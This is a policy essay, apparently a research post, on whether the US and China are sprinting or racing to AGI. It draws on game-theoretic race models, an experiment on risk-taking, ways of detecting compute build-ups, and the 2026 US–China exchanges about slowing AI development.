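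Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the model's assumptions that the highest score always wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. Their decisiveness parameter, m, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

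When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state so little that the race is safe in all three information settings. At middling levels, the risk is highest when each state knows only its own capability, so openness helps. Public knowledge becomes the riskiest setting only when decisiveness is high, with the switch at m = 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Relaxing the other assumption, so that the loser can also cause a disaster, raises the overall risk. Weaker states take more precautions, because their choices matter even if they lose, but this effect is outweighed by another: states get less of the benefit of their own precautions, which tempts them to take fewer. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that it is better for capabilities to be public in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but they warn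 readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

Both models are about how capable a known rival is. They assume that every team is racing, whereas Belfield asks whether the rival is sprinting at all. The difference shows when Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the missile gap. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think they were far behind and give way. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have taken the risks they did if Soviet leaders had backed up the boast. But the Soviets had almost no missiles to show. Learning that there was no Soviet build-up would have calmed the Americans, and nothing in either model suggests that this knowledge would have been dangerous. However, the same spies may find out both whether a rival is sprinting and how capable it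 is. A government that looks for a rival sprint may discover that one exists and is only slightly behind its own, which is when the models predict the most reckless behaviour.

### Finding out that a rival has stopped

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and tries to explain the difficulty.

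In their model, two firms advance a technology and risk a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Past a certain point, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too.

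If a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind and remains exposed to a disaster until the other notices. If this delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing course alone. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still rather stop second, so they overshoot, but by less as the delay shrinks.

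Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may never be willing to stop. The outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. With low trust, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which they never stop. With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk, and the chance that two willing firms race forever is limited and falls quickly as trust grows.

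Faster monitoring can help or hurt. It helps a firm that stops first, because the rival finds out and follows sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by racing on for a while to see whether its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay in finding out that a rival has stopped is longer than about 2.3 periods, the firms can still stop together. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they race to disaster. Below about 0.56 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Such low trust is enough only because a joint stop in this example is worth more than eight times as much as racing on.

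Almost three years passed between the German army turning down a full-scale programme and the Americans finding convincing evidence that Germany was not sprinting. But earlier news might not have stopped the Americans, because they were also at war with Japan. In the model, a firm that learns its rival has stopped has no other reason to go on.

### An experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a rival taking risks. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won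 a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum risk as with 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. After an opponent played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round roughly doubled. This is what one would expect in a security dilemma, but the result is not very robust. The coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance in the registered form of the analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

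The evidence for the title's claim is weaker still. Players who were further ahead took fewer risks if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Players could see their opponent's progress and previous choice, so they could not be wrong about whether the other side was racing. A version that hid the opponent's choices would come closer to Belfield's question.

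### What could reveal an AI sprint

Computing power is the most promising of the signs that Belfield suggests watching. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which makes secret AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes. But a sprint on Belfield's scale would need many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. This might show up on the electricity grid, unless the state generated the power itself. The reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much.

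Monitoring the grid requires help from electricity companies, which a rival state is unlikely to allow. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power continuously, as data centres do. Researchers are not sure how many large data centres there are. A 2023 estimate cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and probably misses some in China.

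The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images to check what companies publish. The research group Epoch AI uses such images to map American data centres. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, however, the group warns that sites under 100 megawatts are easier to miss and could add up to a lot of computing power. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an obstacle.

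Even a complete map of the data centres would not show what they were for. Epoch AI says it may be unable to tell who is using one. In 1961, analysts who recognised a launch site in a photograph knew its purpose, but a data centre built for a commercial chatbot may look the same from above as one built for a state sprint. For a very large programme, false alarms are therefore probably a bigger problem than missed sprints.

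The other signs are harder to read:

- Researchers who stop publishing may give an early warning. American physicists began concealing fission results around 1940, well before their own government had committed serious money. But companies also keep research secret for commercial reasons.
- Government budgets show what a state admits to spending. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP in secret, although it had the cover of a war.
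- Spies and whistleblowers are the most likely to learn what a project is for. Even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people who might talk, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. Rotblat's silence shows that threats can work, though.

A rival may also fake a lead, as Missy Cummings warned. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduce the collection that includes her essay and compare this to start-ups whose human staff secretly do the work of a supposedly intelligent machine. AI systems were much more brittle when Cummings wrote, and it is now harder to fake a lead with a model that outsiders can test. But outsiders cannot test a system that a government says it is keeping secret, just as the Americans could not count Khrushchev's missiles in 1958.

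## Is anyone racing to AGI? The evidence as of late 2026

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. This is almost exactly what Belfield expected, an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for more government involvement. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give whoever builds it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

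Neither point is evidence that China is sprinting to build AGI. A technology can be decisive without anyone rushing to build it, and stealing secrets is much cheaper than a crash programme. The spying may even be a reason to hold back until the labs are secure, given how much spies helped the Soviet bomb programme.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report about a meeting in 2017 between Sam Altman of OpenAI and American intelligence officials. Altman said that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official eventually decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." China did publish a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but this was a goal for its industry rather than a crash programme to build AGI.

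### Is China trying, and is it sprinting?

Eight years later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, they write that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and may not want it. The leaders mainly want AI to bring economic growth that does not depend on cheap exports.

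Official documents mostly fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry, and Transformer points out that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". But this is weak evidence, because a government running a secret sprint would also keep it out of its published plans. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power. This is stronger evidence, because a state AGI project would need to centralise it and would struggle to hide doing so.

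Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) describes Chinese companies trying instead to get more out of fewer chips, win users by giving models away, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. Chan thinks this is partly government policy and partly necessity, since American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

But necessity can't be the whole explanation. When the US relaxed its controls on the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders" in November 2026. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a few years would presumably buy every chip it could, whereas one that expected a long contest, or feared that Washington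 would cut it off again, might sensibly build up its own industry first. The import limits are therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI now, but not against a long-term ambition to lead.

The opposing case, that China is pursuing AGI, draws on some of the same documents. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued that the Chinese government does not see AGI and practical uses as competing goals. In its account, wide use of AI pays for frontier research and keeps it popular, while the research gives China control of the underlying technology. The analysis traces references to general AI back to the 2017 national plan. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power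 across several clouds and explore new paths to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

Some of this depends on a generous reading. The passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes from the AI+ plan concern scientific models, software agents and "AI-native enterprises", and the analyst describes these as applied AGI. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". More than 120 businesses took part in Inner Mongolia's competition for applications of it, and probably few of them were trying to build AI that matches the human mind.

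The Beijing institute is harder to dismiss, because its stated aim is AGI by any definition. But its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and thinks that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So the state is backing a real attempt to build AGI, but one that does not require the enormous data centres that American companies are building.

Chinese companies are more open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts who used to be sure China was not pursuing AGI are becoming less certain. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes across as devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more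 about AI that could improve itself without human intervention. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that some Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about "trying to unleash" such self-improvement. Chorzempa admits to being an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously.

China is therefore trying to build AGI, at least through several of its companies and with some state support, but the public evidence does not show a sprint. Belfield's yardstick of 0.4% of GDP would be about $80 billion a year for China's roughly $20 trillion economy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues strongly for measures against Chinese AI, says that Beijing has put "tens of billions of dollars" into AI and semiconductors together, apparently over many years. Companies also invest their own money, but the start-ups are small by American standards. Zhipu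 AI raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### How close is China?

The US leads China by much more in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of Huawei's 2026 chips at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that the US would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. But in May 2026 Anthropic described the best American models as "at least several months ahead" of China's.

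According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have kept up through talent, smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). On 16 November the US government moved to restrict these rentals. Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese labs also publish genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

Chorzempa describes the Chinese labs as "fast followers". A lab can stay a few months behind the leader without sprinting itself, because it can learn from the leader's work at a fraction of the cost. American spending therefore speeds up Chinese progress to some extent. Following is not an obvious way to get to AGI first, but a follower could overtake if the leader stopped, so a small gap still worries people who would like the US to slow down.

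### Defending a lead

Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, but most of its argument would hold even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. China has the only labs outside the US with the talent and money to pursue frontier AI, and the Party has power over them. If one of those labs had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure. AI could also let an authoritarian state use fewer people to repress its citizens.

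Anthropic therefore wants the US to close the loopholes in its chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without that lead, it expects a close race in which companies on both sides release models without proper precautions. It also objects to the word "race", because there may be no finish line.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence does not refute this, since a country can become dangerous without sprinting. The point about precautions also agrees with the race models, in which a leader takes fewer risks when the others are far behind. But the leading American companies are close together. A two-year lead over China would give the United States some room to slow down, but any one company would have little while its domestic competitors carried on.

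Tighter controls also risk making China try harder. Anthropic replies that Beijing was funding its chip industry years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence it will catch up. This is a fair answer about chips, but less so about what Chinese leaders conclude from American intentions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but not to assume they are wrong.

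### The American sprint

Two of the three questions are easy to answer for the leading American companies. They say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and they are spending far more than in Belfield's example. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings, nearly eight times the $84 billion that Belfield gave for a sprint in 2022. That is roughly 2% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion, or five times the yardstick. The four companies average about 0.5% each, so a typical one is spending a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did.

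The comparison is incomplete. Unlike the Manhattan Project, these data centres are expected to earn money from customers, and much of their capacity will run existing products rather than develop new ones. Some of it will be outside the US. The total also omits spending by AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although adding all of it would count some money twice, because they rent computing power from the same cloud companies. Still, spending a fifth of the $650 billion on building more capable AI would be enough to meet Belfield's yardstick.

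There is more disagreement about whether they are close to AGI. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. But Anthropic can point to recent results. With help from its model Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The AI companies are in a race as well as a sprint, since each can see that the others are competing. Belfield's warning about imaginary rivals therefore does not fit their fear of one another. Researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them founded Anthropic, which is now one of the companies that others have to keep up with.

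The warning applies much better to the use of China as a justification. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited China to support every policy the company asked for, including looser copyright rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US.

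It is easy to make too much of these motives, and the claims about China need checking whoever makes them. The Army had an interest in playing down the missile gap, but it was still closer to the truth than the Air Force. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported some of the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

If everyone in Washington became convinced that China was not sprinting to AGI, American AI companies would probably spend almost as much, because they would still be competing for the same customers and researchers. Policy would change more, because lawmakers would find it easier to require safety tests and harder to justify exempting companies from other rules. A mistaken belief in a Chinese sprint may therefore do less to cause the American one than to discourage lawmakers from regulating it.

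Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because acting on it could make it come true. In a small example reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chinese labs have talked more about AGI since then, as we would expect if the argument is right. But DeepSeek's success and the rapid progress of American models could have caused this even without the American rhetoric.

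### What Trump and Xi said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter asking the US and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown that weekend. Emily Forlini wrote in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that both governments had rejected the idea. Trump clearly had, posting that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!"

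Beijing's answer was less clear. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected to fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). When a reporter asked him the next day about the calls for a slowdown, he neither accepted nor refused one, but said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Amodei still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which may explain why some people there took the proposal as an attempt to freeze the American lead.

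Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Two days later Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" and rejected closer cooperation. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

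In 2026 the President thinks the US is "leading China by a lot" and treats that as a reason to keep going. This is almost the reverse of the missile gap, when the argument for a build-up was that the US was falling behind. It also casts some doubt on Anthropic's view that a large lead gives the best prospects for working with China on safety, because a lead can make negotiating look unnecessary even though it may give a government more room to negotiate.

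The leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", although Trump said they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. He said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead.

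An agreement about military decisions could prevent a terrible accident, and an incident channel might help to contain one. But neither government could use them to find out whether the other was sprinting to AGI or had stopped. Without a way to check, they would have to take even a clear promise to slow down almost entirely on trust.

### Employees who stay and employees who leave

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. Like Einstein and Szilárd, they were experts asking a government to act on a dangerous technology, but they asked it to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This fits Belfield's third lesson, that scientists should not easily give up their power, since the signatories used theirs to ask for a way to slow down. However, they could sign while keeping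 their jobs, so many of them are still helping with the sprint.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Belfield's advice does not quite settle whether they should, because it was meant for scientists who find that they are not in a race and have no influence. The companies are racing each other, so the decision depends on how much influence the staff have. If they leave, the companies will lose useful skills but also the employees most likely to object.

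Leaving a project can be a way to influence it if those who leave are free to explain why, which Rotblat was not. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade spread widely online. Forlini reports that Altman and Amodei responded by repeating their earlier calls for a slowdown. Because those calls were not new and Trump dismissed them again, it is hard to say how much the warning achieved.

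Employees who stay at an AI company because of China should want to know whether China is racing to AGI. Others stay because a less careful American company might build it first. This second group has better evidence that its rival is racing, but staff at every other company can say the same about the company this group works for.
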